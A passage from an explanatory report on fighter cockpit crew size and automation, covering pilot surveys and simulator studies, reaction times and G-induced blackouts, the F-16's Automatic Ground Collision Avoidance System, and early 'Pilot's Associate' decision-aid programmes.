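The four pilots also rated how much each technology would improve the mission. Four of the seven came out as most important:

- Sensor fusion, which combines the output of several sensors into one picture and would mainly help with finding targets.
- A data link, which would bring new orders and threat locations into the cockpit without a voice message.
- A helmet-mounted display, of the kind the F-15E now has.
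- A head-steered sensor, which points where the pilot's head points.

The pilots gave only moderate ratings to directional audio, speech recognition and the Pilot's Associate, an experimental electronic adviser. They could see uses for the adviser, including spotting faults, proposing a new route and suggesting tactics against missiles. Montecalvo and colleagues did not know why it had not rated higher, but suggested that its benefits may have been hard to imagine from still pictures because it resembled nothing in the pilots' own aircraft.

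All four favoured technologies gather, combine or display information, and the pilot still makes the decisions. The pilots may have wanted better information more than advice, or they may have preferred what they already understood. Four people's ratings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What happened when pilots flew the new displays

The programme's next test measured performance as well as opinion. *Integrated Mission/Precision Attack Cockpit Technology (IMPACT)* (1996), by Boucek, Orr and colleagues, reports on 18 pilots, of whom 16 had flown fighters and two had flown B-52 bombers. Each pilot flew both a cockpit based on the front seat of the F-15E and a new one with a helmet-mounted display, directional warning sounds and two 10-by-10-inch screens. Comparing each pilot's results in the two cockpits removed the effect of differences in skill between pilots.

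The pilots flew eight scored runs of about 12 minutes, again hunting a Scud launcher at night. Four missile threats appeared in each run, two in front of the pilot and two behind or high above. The pilot had to turn his head until each threat, a small green circle, came into the helmet's 40-degree field of view, and then release chaff. If he took longer than 20 seconds, the threat disappeared and counted as missed.

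In the older cockpit, a warning display gave the threat's rough direction but not its height. Pilots often turned the whole aircraft to put the threat off one wing, levelled out and searched up and down. In the new cockpit, a line in the helmet display led them to it, while the large screen showed its range and type. This made a substantial difference:

| Measure | F-15E-based cockpit | New cockpit |
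|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a threat | 12.95 seconds | 8.43 seconds |
| Threats found within 20 seconds | Baseline | About 20% more |
| Average SWAT workload while finding threats | 50.78 | 33.20 |

The time fell by 4.5 seconds, or about a third, and average workload fell from above the warning level of 40 to below it. Pilots also stayed closer to their planned course while searching, because they did not have to turn the aircraft as much. Sixteen of the 18 said the helmet display was a great improvement for finding threats.

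The improvement did not extend to the attack itself, a pop-up attack in which the jet approaches low, climbs steeply and then dives at the target. Boucek and colleagues found no significant difference between the cockpits in flying accuracy or workload, although they had expected the helmet display to help pilots line up faster and more smoothly. Once the manoeuvre began, pilots tended to concentrate on the head-up display, which was the same in both cockpits. Some began to use the helmet symbols properly only in the later runs, so more practice might have produced a gain. A display that helps pilots find threats faster may still do little for another part of the back-seater's job.

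At medium altitude, some pilots in the new cockpit strayed far from their planned height and speed. The difference was not statistically significant, but Boucek and colleagues worried that the helmet display might encourage pilots to look outside for threats and neglect their instruments. A second crew member could notice such a lapse.

These measurements are much better than the ratings from the first test, but they address a narrower question, because every pilot flew alone in both cockpits. Boucek and colleagues chose tasks that F-15E crews share, and hoped the new equipment would give one pilot at least as much situation awareness as a crew of two. Their results show only that pilots flying alone did better with the new displays than with the old ones. A weapon systems officer could also have searched the sky or read out the threat's position, but nobody timed a crew doing that.

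The threats also suited the equipment, because the system had the location of each one and pointed to it. Boucek and colleagues describe no false warnings. In combat, a pilot would have to decide whether to trust the line shown in the helmet before spending several seconds following it.

### The Navy survey of 1993

Surveys can cover far more missions and aircraft than a simulator test. Britt and Cain sent about 950 questionnaires to Navy air wings and received 290 replies, from 153 pilots and 137 naval flight officers. The respondents flew the single-seat F/A-18, the two-seat F-14 and A-6, and the four-seat EA-6B, which jams enemy radars. Nearly half had flown in combat.

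The survey covered six missions:

- air superiority, or fighting for control of the air
- close air support for troops on the ground
- interdiction, or attacks on targets further behind the front, against low or medium threats
- interdiction against high threats
- interdiction at night and in all weather
- suppression of enemy air defences

For each mission, respondents rated whether one person could succeed and survive, and then whether two could. They did this first for their present aircraft, imagining it with a different number of seats if necessary, and again for a future aircraft designed for the crew it carried. Britt and Cain did not describe the future technology, so each respondent had to imagine it.

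Pilots and flight officers from the multi-seat aircraft preferred two seats in the future aircraft for every mission. F/A-18 pilots preferred one seat for every mission except night and all-weather interdiction, for which they had no significant preference. Even in their current jet, they saw no significant advantage in flying alone on that mission or against high threats.

The next table gives the percentage who rated one seat and two seats as equally good in a future aircraft.

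| Mission | Survival: pilots | Survival: flight officers | Success: pilots | Success: flight officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 49% | 26% | 33% | 22% |
| Close air support | 48% | 28% | 33% | 19% |
| Low/medium-threat interdiction | 51% | 31% | 35% | 24% |
| High-threat interdiction | 37% | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| Night/all-weather interdiction | 37% | 14% | 29% | 9% |
| Suppression of air defences | 55% | 35% | 44% | 23% |

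The percentages leave out anyone who thought one seat was better, so the remaining respondents did not all want a second person. Even so, fewer respondents saw the two arrangements as equal for high-threat and night missions than for any others. Respondents were also more willing to believe that one person could survive a mission than complete it.

On average, respondents expected new technology to reduce the workload modestly in all six missions, with the largest reductions in low- or medium-threat interdiction and the suppression of air defences. F/A-18 pilots were the most optimistic, while flight officers expected the workload to stay about the same.

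The EA-6B answers are relevant to the Navy's later decision to halve the crew in the EA-18G. EA-6B pilots and flight officers were fairly confident that two people could suppress air defences successfully, but not that one could. However, the survey covered only crews of one or two, not their usual four, and Britt and Cain acknowledged that this could have affected the answers. The survey also predates the EA-18G's equipment, so it cannot show how much work that equipment leaves for the crew.

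### Whether respondents defended their own jobs

Britt and Cain recognised that the flight officers had a stake in the answer, because they were judging whether the Navy still needed flight officers. They also found that people usually favoured the number of seats they already had. F/A-18 pilots, too, had a reason to defend flying alone.

Self-interest cannot explain all of the answers, however. F-14 and A-6 pilots would keep a seat in either design, yet they still preferred to fly with a second crew member. They may have favoured what they were used to, but they also knew what the second crew member did for them. F-14 flight officers doubted that a one-seat version of their present jet would survive or succeed in air superiority, but they thought a future single-seat fighter could do both, even though their own jobs were at stake.

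How crews ranked the missions is more informative than their overall support for two seats. All four aircraft communities broadly agreed on where a flight officer contributes most, particularly high-threat and night interdiction. A wish to protect jobs would raise the ratings for two seats on every mission, but it would not easily explain why F/A-18 pilots became less enthusiastic about flying alone on the same missions. This agreement is not proof, because crews could share a mistaken belief and single pilots did well in the 1985 bad-weather simulation.

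An Air Force survey by Starr and Welch in 1991 had reached a similar general conclusion. It asked six groups of pilots whether automation could replace navigators, weapon systems officers and electronic warfare officers, and the answers varied with the mission and the aircraft. Some single-seat pilots complained, as Trotter had, of delay and confusion between two decision-makers, but pilots who flew with a second crew member rarely did. Starr and Welch surveyed only pilots, so Britt and Cain added flight officers.

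Only about 30% of those who received the Navy questionnaire replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. F/A-18 pilots made up less than a fifth of the respondents, so the combined results lean towards the views of crews who already flew with someone else. Britt and Cain write that the results confirmed their initial belief that one pilot could handle some missions but that technology was not ready for all of them.

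### The comparison these studies left out

To separate the value of a second crew member from the value of new equipment, a study would need four arrangements: one person and two people, each in the old cockpit and the new one. The 1985 simulation changed the number of people in the F/A-18, while Boucek and colleagues changed the equipment and kept one pilot. Montecalvo and colleagues covered three of the four arrangements, but an experimenter played the second crew member, and they used a story in place of the new cockpit.

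None of these studies tested the new equipment with a crew of two. A weapon systems officer with a large threat display might have found missiles sooner than a pilot who also had to fly, or might have added only more talk on the intercom. Combining the separate results cannot settle this, because the missions and measures differed. The new displays saved a lone pilot 4.5 seconds per threat, but there is no comparable figure for the time a back-seater would have saved.

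## How fast pilots decide, and when automation must act first

The value of a few seconds depends on how far the aircraft travel in them. Two jets flying straight at each other at 500 knots close at 1,000 knots, or about 514 metres a second. In the 4.5 seconds that the new displays saved Boucek and colleagues' pilots, those jets would come 2.3 kilometres closer. A person may need a quarter of a second for one response and ten seconds for another, so the common argument that humans are too slow for combat at such speeds and that machines must therefore decide is right about only some tasks.

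### Reactions, choices and conversations

In a simple reaction test, a person waits for one signal and gives one response, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Laboratory experiments usually find reaction times of about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds for a visual signal. Most of the volunteers are not pilots, and they sit still with nothing else to do. Their times are therefore close to the fastest a pilot could manage rather than typical of combat.

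Choosing among several responses takes longer. The psychologist William Edmund Hick described the pattern in 1952, and one form of Hick's law is:

T = b × log₂(n + 1)

Here T is the average reaction time, n is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response, and b is a constant that depends on the person and the task. The 1 allows for the possibility that no signal comes. For illustration, if b is 0.2 seconds, the average reaction time is 0.2 × log₂ 2, or 0.2 seconds, with one possible signal, 0.4 seconds with three, and 0.6 seconds with seven. Going from three signals to seven therefore adds only 0.2 seconds, though it more than doubles the number of choices.

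Under Hick's law, a pilot who has rehearsed seven responses to seven different warnings might pick one in well under a second. But the law describes responses to signals whose meaning the person already knows, so it can't be used to estimate how long a pilot needs to work out whether a contact is a drone or a car.

The simulator results from Boucek and colleagues reflect a pilot's real work more closely. Even with the helmet display, finding an expected missile threat took 8.43 seconds on average. Most of that time must have been spent turning and searching, since the reaction itself is so short.

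Conversation is also slow. In the U.S. Naval Institute magazine, Trotter argued against talking between the seats but did not say how many seconds it takes. At about 150 words a minute, an ordinary rate for English speech, a five-word report and a two-word reply take 2.8 seconds, or about three with a short pause. This estimate is rough because it uses a general speaking rate rather than measurements of fighter crews, who use clipped phrases but may also have to repeat them.

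A message that passes through a third person takes longer still. AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes* describes a near-collision in fog at Austin, Texas, where a FedEx cargo jet almost landed on a Southwest airliner. Thea Feyereisen of Honeywell says a controller must hear an alert in the tower, then wait for the radio to be free before warning the pilots. A direct warning in the cockpit could have given the FedEx pilots another 28 seconds. Honeywell sells cockpit warning software, and airliner landings happen much more slowly than fighter combat, but the case shows how software can give pilots more time to decide instead of deciding for them.

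A person who unexpectedly has to take over control must notice the problem, understand what the vehicle is doing, choose a response and move the controls. In experiments, drivers of automated cars commonly take several seconds to do this, though times vary widely. In Aviation Today (2018), Flynn, a test pilot who worked on collision avoidance for the F-16 and F-35, cited a figure of 1.5 seconds, from extensive testing, for how soon an alert fighter pilot would react to the ground. That figure applies to a pilot who is already flying and oriented. A safety pilot watching an AI agent fly a practice dogfight may need longer.

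| What the pilot does | Time | Distance closed at 1,000 knots | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to one expected signal | 0.25 seconds | 130 metres | General laboratory experiments |
| Chooses among seven practised responses | 0.6 seconds | 310 metres | Hick's law with an illustrative constant |
| Reacts to the ground ahead | 1.5 seconds | 770 metres | A test pilot's figure |
| Completes a short spoken exchange | 3 seconds | 1.5 kilometres | Estimate from general speaking rates |
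| Finds a missile threat with a helmet display | 8.43 seconds | 4.3 kilometres | 18 pilots in a simulator |

The only detailed pilot measurement in the table is the longest time. Laboratory reaction times don't measure most of what pilots do, so they are weak evidence that pilots can keep up.

### What high acceleration does to the pilot

All of these times apply only while the pilot is conscious. In a hard turn, acceleration presses the pilot into the seat and drives blood from the head towards the legs. Pilots measure this acceleration in g, or multiples of normal gravity. They resist its effects with inflatable trousers and a straining technique that tightens the muscles, but they can still pass out if too little blood reaches the brain. Flight surgeons call this g-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC.

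Surveys suggest that G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) is fairly common. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring*, a review article, reports that 14.8% of 809 British fighter aircrew had experienced it, compared with 9% of 65 Australian fighter pilots and 8.2% of 594 Chinese pilots and aircrew. Nearly all the Australians had experienced disturbed vision or thinking. These figures are self-reported, and some pilots may prefer not to mention a blackout.

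A pilot can begin a turn feeling capable and lose consciousness seconds later, before the turn ends. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* gives an average time to unconsciousness of 9.70 seconds from the rapid onset of acceleration above 5 g. An older, widely known curve put the time at 5 seconds, falling to 2 as the acceleration increased. In a US Navy study that took 935 people to the point of unconsciousness, with acceleration building more gradually, the average was 12.65 seconds.

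Recovery takes about as long. According to *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, unconsciousness lasted an average of 10.4 seconds in 760 episodes, ranging from 1 to 38 seconds. People came round sooner when the acceleration dropped quickly, because blood returned to the brain sooner. A jet diving vertically at 500 knots would lose about 2,700 metres, or nearly 9,000 feet, in 10.4 seconds.

The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a fatal F-16 crash in Nevada in April 2018 shows how little time a pilot may have to recover. The pilot, from the Thunderbirds display team, flew upside down for about 22 seconds at roughly 5,500 feet above the ground. He then pulled down into a half-loop and reached 8.56 g after five seconds. The inverted flight had pushed blood towards his head, which lowered his tolerance for the hard pull. He lost consciousness for about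 five seconds and began to move the controls again about one second before impact, too late to recover.

Another F-16 pilot had more height to spare. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness during a high-g manoeuvre in December 2025, and that his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. The pilot of an accompanying aircraft radioed him repeatedly until he woke and pulled up. This supports Trotter's argument that pilots in a formation can look after one another, but only when the emergency lasts long enough for somebody to notice it and speak. A weapon systems officer would notice sooner than a wingman, but experiences the same g-forces as the pilot and may black out too.

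### How long a person has to review a decision

To compare tasks, it helps to work out the *review window*, the time a person has to consider what the software has found or recommended. It is the time until the decision is needed, minus the time that the machine uses for sensing, computing and displaying the result:

W = T − (S + C + D)

Suppose two aircraft are closing at 1,000 knots and will cover 30 kilometres, in about 58 seconds, before the pilot must decide whether to fire. If sensing takes 2 seconds, computing 1 and display 1, the review window is about 54 seconds. In that time the pilot could check the contact with another sensor, ask a wingman and still reject the software's advice. These figures are illustrative, and a real missile's range and flight time would change when the decision is needed.

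A close-range shot may last less than a second as one jet crosses in front of another. If it lasts 0.8 seconds and the machine uses 0.3, the pilot has half a second left, less than the 0.6 seconds needed to choose among seven practised responses. Pilots can still hit such targets because they see the shot developing and start to act before it arrives. They do not have time to wait for a recommendation, consider it and approve it. The pilot would have to give permission before the shot appears or accept that the machine will fire without permission.

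Even a 54-second window leaves only 5.4 seconds for each of ten contacts. That is enough for a short spoken exchange about each, but less than the 8.43 seconds it took to find one threat in the simulator. Software that ranks the contacts could help, provided the pilot does not have to check the ranking from scratch. A second person could also help by reviewing five of the contacts.

Much of the work in a combat aircraft is slower than either example. On the night of 13 April 2024, most of the American fighters fired about one missile every two and a half minutes until they ran out. Some shots must have come much closer together, but crews still had time to ask what a contact was and who was below it. A crew would be too slow to respond to a missile already close to the aircraft, which is why the ALE-47 decoy dispenser has a fully automatic mode.

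The window measures only the time available. A pilot may spend all 54 seconds studying the wrong contact, and a brief approval may satisfy the rules on the use of force in some circumstances but not in others. Missing data can also eliminate the window. On 22 March, an airliner struck a fire engine on a runway at New York's LaGuardia airport. According to AviationPros, the airport's surface-detection system had failed to activate, partly because vehicles were moving close together. The fire engine also had no transponder. Preliminary information indicates that it received clearance to cross only 12 seconds before the aircraft touched down.

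### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

An unconscious pilot cannot review an automated decision, however far away the ground is. The US Air Force has fitted many F-16s with software for this case, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It prevents controlled flight into terrain, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues define as an accident in which a properly functioning aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. The *Auto GCAS* page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

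Engineers had first tried warnings, but even a perfect warning cannot help a pilot who cannot hear it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had six different manual warning systems before Auto GCAS. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that the warnings usually came late or very low and were sometimes false.

Auto GCAS works in five steps:

1. **Terrain data.** The software takes the jet's position from satellite navigation and looks up the height of the surrounding ground in a digital map stored on board.
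2. **Prediction.** It calculates where the jet is heading and the path a recovery would follow, then compares these with the terrain.
3. **Trigger.** It waits until the last moment at which its recovery would still clear the ground.
4. **Recovery.** It takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
5. **Return of control.** It hands the aircraft back when the danger has passed. The pilot can override it.

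The system can trigger late because it pulls up hard. In a 30-degree dive at 500 knots, a simple calculation gives a height loss of about 230 metres during a 5 g pull-up, against about 900 metres at 2 g. A system limited to 2 g would therefore have to take control about four times as high, and would interrupt many dives that the pilot meant to fly. The calculation treats the pull-up as part of a circle with radius v² ÷ ((n − 1) × 9.8), where v is the speed in metres a second and n is the pull in g, and multiplies that radius by 1 − cos 30° to get the height loss. It ignores the time needed to roll level and build up acceleration.

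*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US aviation regulator by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), also links hard recoveries to fewer unwanted activations. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, describes the military requirement as both aggressive and timely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one of the first saves, the jet recovered just over 500 feet above the ground.

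### Why preventing a crash comes third

The engineers gave Auto GCAS three priorities, and avoiding the ground is the last of them. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains the design for an open-source version, lists them in this order:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not make a flight more dangerous. If it cannot verify the jet's attitude, meaning which way up it is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up from a false reading could fly the jet into the ground.
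- **Do not interfere.** It must stay out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
- **Avoid ground collisions.** It acts only when it has satisfied the first two conditions.

The order follows from how pilots behave. If software keeps pulling up when nothing is wrong, pilots turn it off and lose its protection. LeClair and colleagues found that pilots of small civil aircraft also often ignore or disable warning systems that go off too frequently. They also accept that military versions will sometimes activate unnecessarily, because combat jets fly so close to the ground.

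The late trigger serves the second priority. By the time Auto GCAS acts, a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so the software overrides very few decisions a pilot is actually making. It resembles McDaniel's monitored automation but does not need anyone to be watching.

### How many aircraft and pilots it has saved

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the latest dated count, from December 2026. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, credited the ground collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s as she announced its installation on Israeli F-16s. Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same totals and counts them as 12 saves since late 2014. One of those jets must have had two pilots aboard, so having a second pilot had not been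 enough to prevent the emergency.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by AFRL, the US Air Force research laboratory that helped develop Auto GCAS, gives a slightly lower figure of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. The page may be older. Both organisations have an interest in a high count, but a save is easier to judge here than in most safety programmes, because the software acts so late that the jet would very probably have crashed without it.

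The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 accidents of this kind, but 12 saves cannot confirm that figure. The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 has had no such accidents in the more than eight years since installation. This cannot be true of every F-16, because the Thunderbird pilot died in 2018, after the system had entered service.

Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that supplies its fighter forces, reports that testing before the system entered service ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups with no failures. The system could still have rare faults, because a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no failures in 1,670 attempts about 19% of the time.

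### What it cannot do

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions with other aircraft, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. It also relies on satellite navigation, an accurate terrain map and healthy aircraft computers. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te told NOWnews that people should not blame the accident on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes data from the jet's mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed.

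Auto GCAS can also be hard to add to an existing jet. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, but the system needs digital ones, so engineers had to develop a hybrid. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight-control software in July 2026 and was still testing it with Taiwan in October.

Good results in the F-16 do not guarantee good results in other aircraft. LeClair and colleagues describe 53 flights with an experimental version of the system on a small civil aircraft, using an ordinary autopilot that could not pull as hard as a fighter's. The system avoided the terrain in reconstructions of real accidents and had few unwanted activations, but the flights exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

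### Why pilots came to accept it

Fighter pilots once resisted Auto GCAS, as the NASA project manager Mark Skoog recalled in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. The design answered the most obvious objections, because the system does not intervene in normal flying and the pilot can override it. Pilots also have a strong reason to leave it on, since it protects their own lives.

Known cases may have helped pilots trust Auto GCAS, because a colleague's survival is easier to believe in than a laboratory's estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a letter to the developers from a pilot whom the system had saved over the Mediterranean. He wrote that he had known the pilots who died in the two most recent F-16 accidents, both of which Auto GCAS might have prevented. However, this evidence comes from supporters and from a pilot who survived, and a survey of pilots who had experienced unwanted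 activations could be less favourable.

NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a page by the Dutch aerospace research centre, says that cost savings "ultimately sold" the technology. Air Combat Command cites research by an officer named Mapes, who calculated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 in replacement aircraft. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy would also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, which include two-seat jets.

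### What this success supports

Auto GCAS is good evidence that pilots will let a machine take the controls without their approval, and that this can save lives. But the task suits automation unusually well. The only goal is to miss the ground, which does not move and which engineers can map in advance. In a fighter with plenty of thrust, one manoeuvre is nearly always right. If the software pulls up unnecessarily, the pilot may lose an attack run, but the system releases no weapon and can seldom do anything the pilot cannot correct.

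Firing a missile differs on each of these points. The target may be friendly, an enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Firing also has no equivalent of Auto GCAS's late trigger, which can wait until any alert pilot would have pulled up, because two competent pilots may disagree about whether to fire at all.

We also can't infer much from Auto GCAS's record about AI agents that learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The FAA VAIL Project describes a system that makes a prediction, compares it with a map and carries out a fixed response, although NOWnews describes Auto GCAS as using AI. Engineers can inspect and test each of those parts separately. Auto GCAS also controls the aircraft only during a recovery, whereas an agent in a dogfight would have to keep choosing new manoeuvres.

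Extending the idea to mid-air collisions is harder because each aircraft has to send the others its position and motion, quickly and in encrypted form. The Air Force laboratory flew a combined system successfully in 2017 but could not put it into service because it lacked a suitable data link. Friendly jets can exchange this information once they have the equipment, but an enemy jet will not send it.

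## Early attempts to build an electronic crew member

Auto GCAS does one job that engineers could define exactly. In the 1980s, American researchers had tried to build software with a much broader role, sharing a weapon systems officer's work of interpreting threats, revising plans and advising the pilot. They called it an *associate system*, a set of cooperating programs that tracks the situation and the pilot's intent, proposes plans and performs tasks the pilot has authorised.

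Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, count more than 15 major programmes of this kind in at least five countries, at a conservatively estimated cost of $240 million. Miller worked on most of the programmes they describe, so he knew them well but had a stake in how people judged them.

### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA and the US Air Force set up the Pilot's Associate in 1985 to help the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas led two parallel teams, and Miller and Dorneich put each contract at about $40 million. The Good Science Project's history of DARPA's computing research reports that DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell, and that each company was willing to cover half the development costs. Even if the awards are doubled to include the companies' share, each total is well below $40 million,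 so the two accounts may cover different phases of the work. The companies expected the experience to help them win the contract for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, which became the F-22.

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five programs: two that assessed the situation and the aircraft, two that made plans, and an interface with the pilot. Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project and Lizza its manager. To see how the five would work together, suppose a jet is flying low towards its target when an unexpected missile site turns on its radar.

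| Program | Its job | What it would do about the missile site |
|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Interpret what the sensors detect | Identify the radar and estimate whether the site can reach the jet |
| System status | Monitor the jet's own equipment | Check whether a fault, such as a stuck fuel valve, limits the pilot's options |
| Tactics planner | Propose responses to immediate threats | Recommend a turn and the release of decoys |
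| Mission planner | Revise the route and the plan | Look for a way round the site that leaves enough fuel |
| Pilot interface | Decide what to display, and when | Show the threat and the proposed plan, and remove less urgent information |

The example is illustrative, but Lockheed's demonstration in March 1988 included similar events. In a cockpit simulation, the software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares.

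### Inferring what the pilot intends

The software also had to infer what the pilot was trying to do, because asking each time would add to the workload it was supposed to reduce. A pilot who turns away from the missile site probably wants a safe route, while one who turns towards it may want to attack it and need the weapons display.

According to Miller and Dorneich, the American programmes mainly deduced the pilot's intent from the mission plan and what the aircraft could do. If the jet turned at a planned point on the route, the software could treat the pilot as still following the plan, but after a turn anywhere else it had to search for another plan that would explain the turn.

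Lockheed's team recorded the possible explanations in a *plan-and-goal graph*, which links actions to the plans they might belong to, and plans to the goals they serve. The graph was partly meant to address the conflicting advice that the expert programs sometimes gave the pilot because each was built around its own objective. With a shared estimate of what the pilot wanted, the programs could give more coherent recommendations.

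Another approach was to estimate probabilities. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), a memorandum for NASA's Ames research centre, describes a separate prototype that weighed a pilot's possible goals using the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and radar findings. For illustration, suppose the software starts with a 30% chance that the pilot will attack the missile site and a 70% chance that he will fly past it. Suppose also that 80% of pilots who mean to attack would turn towards the site, but only 20% of those who mean to pass it. If the pilot turns towards the site, the probability of an attack becomes:

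(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

An attack is now the more likely explanation, but software that switched to the weapons display would still be wrong 37% of the time. The designer has to decide how certain the software must be before it changes anything the pilot is using.

Pilots also depart from their plans for ordinary reasons. In *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), Wright Laboratory's proceedings of a 1990 workshop, Amalberti and Champigneux described four years of French research on fast, low-level missions. None of the pilots flew the mission exactly as planned. After avoiding a radar near the target, experts returned to their planned approach, which meant ignoring the guidance display for 10 to 30 seconds, while novices followed the display straight to the target. The same manoeuvre could therefore mean different things depending on who was flying, which makes intent hard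 to infer from the plan alone.

### Why the Pilot's Associate did not reach the cockpit

In the 1988 demonstration, the software took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, six times too slow to keep up with a real flight. A second demonstration, in November 1989, used a more complicated mission and ran at about the same rate.

The developers had expected this. They were using general-purpose research computers and planned to move to faster ones as these became available. The Good Science Project reports that computing power improved roughly as they had hoped. But the experts at the 1990 workshop warned that it could be harder than expected to convert the software from Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers, to Ada, which military avionics used. The converted programs might also run inefficiently.

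The software relied on rules that engineers had to write after consulting pilots and other specialists, so faster computers would not have supplied the missing knowledge. Dassault, the French aircraft manufacturer, needed about a dozen experts just for software to filter alarms from the engines, electrical and hydraulic systems, and brakes. Combat tactics are harder to write down as rules because opponents change theirs in response. The Pilot's Associate could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the positions that would result, so some of its advice would have been based on a mistaken assessment of the fight.

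Banks and Lizza acknowledged that the design often needed technology that did not exist. They identified gaps in reasoning about uncertainty, modelling the pilot, and development tools. Engineers also lacked good ways to check that a large set of expert rules would behave correctly.

A related DARPA project for the US Navy had an easier task and was much more successful. Its software helped staff at Pearl Harbor monitor and plan for the Pacific Fleet. By 1987 it had cut some planning work from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, according to the Good Science Project. The developers tested it on the same data that reached the headquarters, and staff did not need answers within seconds. The room was also quieter than a cockpit. The Navy's language system had a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words, while the plans for the Pilot's Associate called for about 50. Expert rules could therefore help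 with military planning, even though they were not ready to advise a fighter pilot in combat.

Miller and Dorneich write that each Pilot's Associate team had completed a full-mission simulation by 1991, but they report no performance scores. In their paper at the 1990 workshop, the developers left experimental validation to this final stage, which was meant to measure the system's usefulness in real time. They based their earlier claims of benefit on preliminary studies and people's opinions. The record shows that the teams built working demonstrations, but not that the software helped a pilot survive or complete a mission.

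### Tests in an attack helicopter

The US Army continued the work with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999. It was designed for attack and scout helicopters, which fly more slowly than fighters and carry two pilots. Army procedures also specify many of the crew's tasks in advance, which makes the crew's intent easier to infer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about fast combat aircraft.

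*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the system's behaviour during about two minutes of a mission. The crew are flying towards the area they have to search, with the route shown on their maps, when the sensors detect an unexpected threat. The software adds "Actions on Contact" to its list of the crew's current tasks, replaces navigation symbols with threat symbols and zooms in on the area around the threat. The crew manoeuvre to avoid detection, scan the area and report what they have found. When they decide to attack, the software infers the new task and may replace the copilot's flight display with a weapons display.

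The system could also respond to a threat that its sensors had missed, such as small-arms fire. It compared the crew's manoeuvres, weapon movements and radio messages with stored patterns to detect signs that they were under attack. This might help a busy crew, but their own behaviour could also trigger false alarms.

The developers therefore let the pilots see and correct the software's guesses. Four small illuminated buttons in each cockpit showed the phase of the mission, the main task of each pilot and the main task of the software. If a button showed the wrong phase or task, the pilot could press it and choose another.

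In early 1998, eight pilots in four crews tested the system in Boeing's simulator. Each crew flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with the associate and two without. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors and conventional automation in every mission, so the comparison isolated the associate's effect better than the fighter studies had isolated that of a second crew member. Pilots rated their workload on the Task Load Index, where a higher score means more work.

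| Measure | Without the associate | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 57 | 46 |
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 |
| Time pressure | 62.1 | 45.7 |
| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 |

All of these reductions except the one in frustration were statistically significant. Pilots also rated their effectiveness more than half a point higher with the associate, on a five-point scale covering four kinds of mission task. But the associate made no significant difference to how they rated their own performance on the workload questionnaire. Miller was still analysing the objective performance data, so the published results show that the pilots found their work easier but don't establish that they did it better.

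The software made mistakes, sometimes switching to "Actions on Contact" when the crew meant to continue past a threat. The pilots overrode or corrected its displays somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then", but they rated its behaviour as almost always predictable. They could turn off any of the automatic display changes, but all eight left them on throughout the full missions. Miller suggests that predictability and the correction buttons made the pilots more tolerant of errors.

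The sample was small, and the developers ran the test. Each pilot had received about 25 hours of training, so the result may not apply to pilots with less training. The programme later ran more than 90 flight tests in a modified Apache, which show that the equipment could operate in a real helicopter. Miller and Dorneich give no measured results from those flights.

### How pilots gave the software authority

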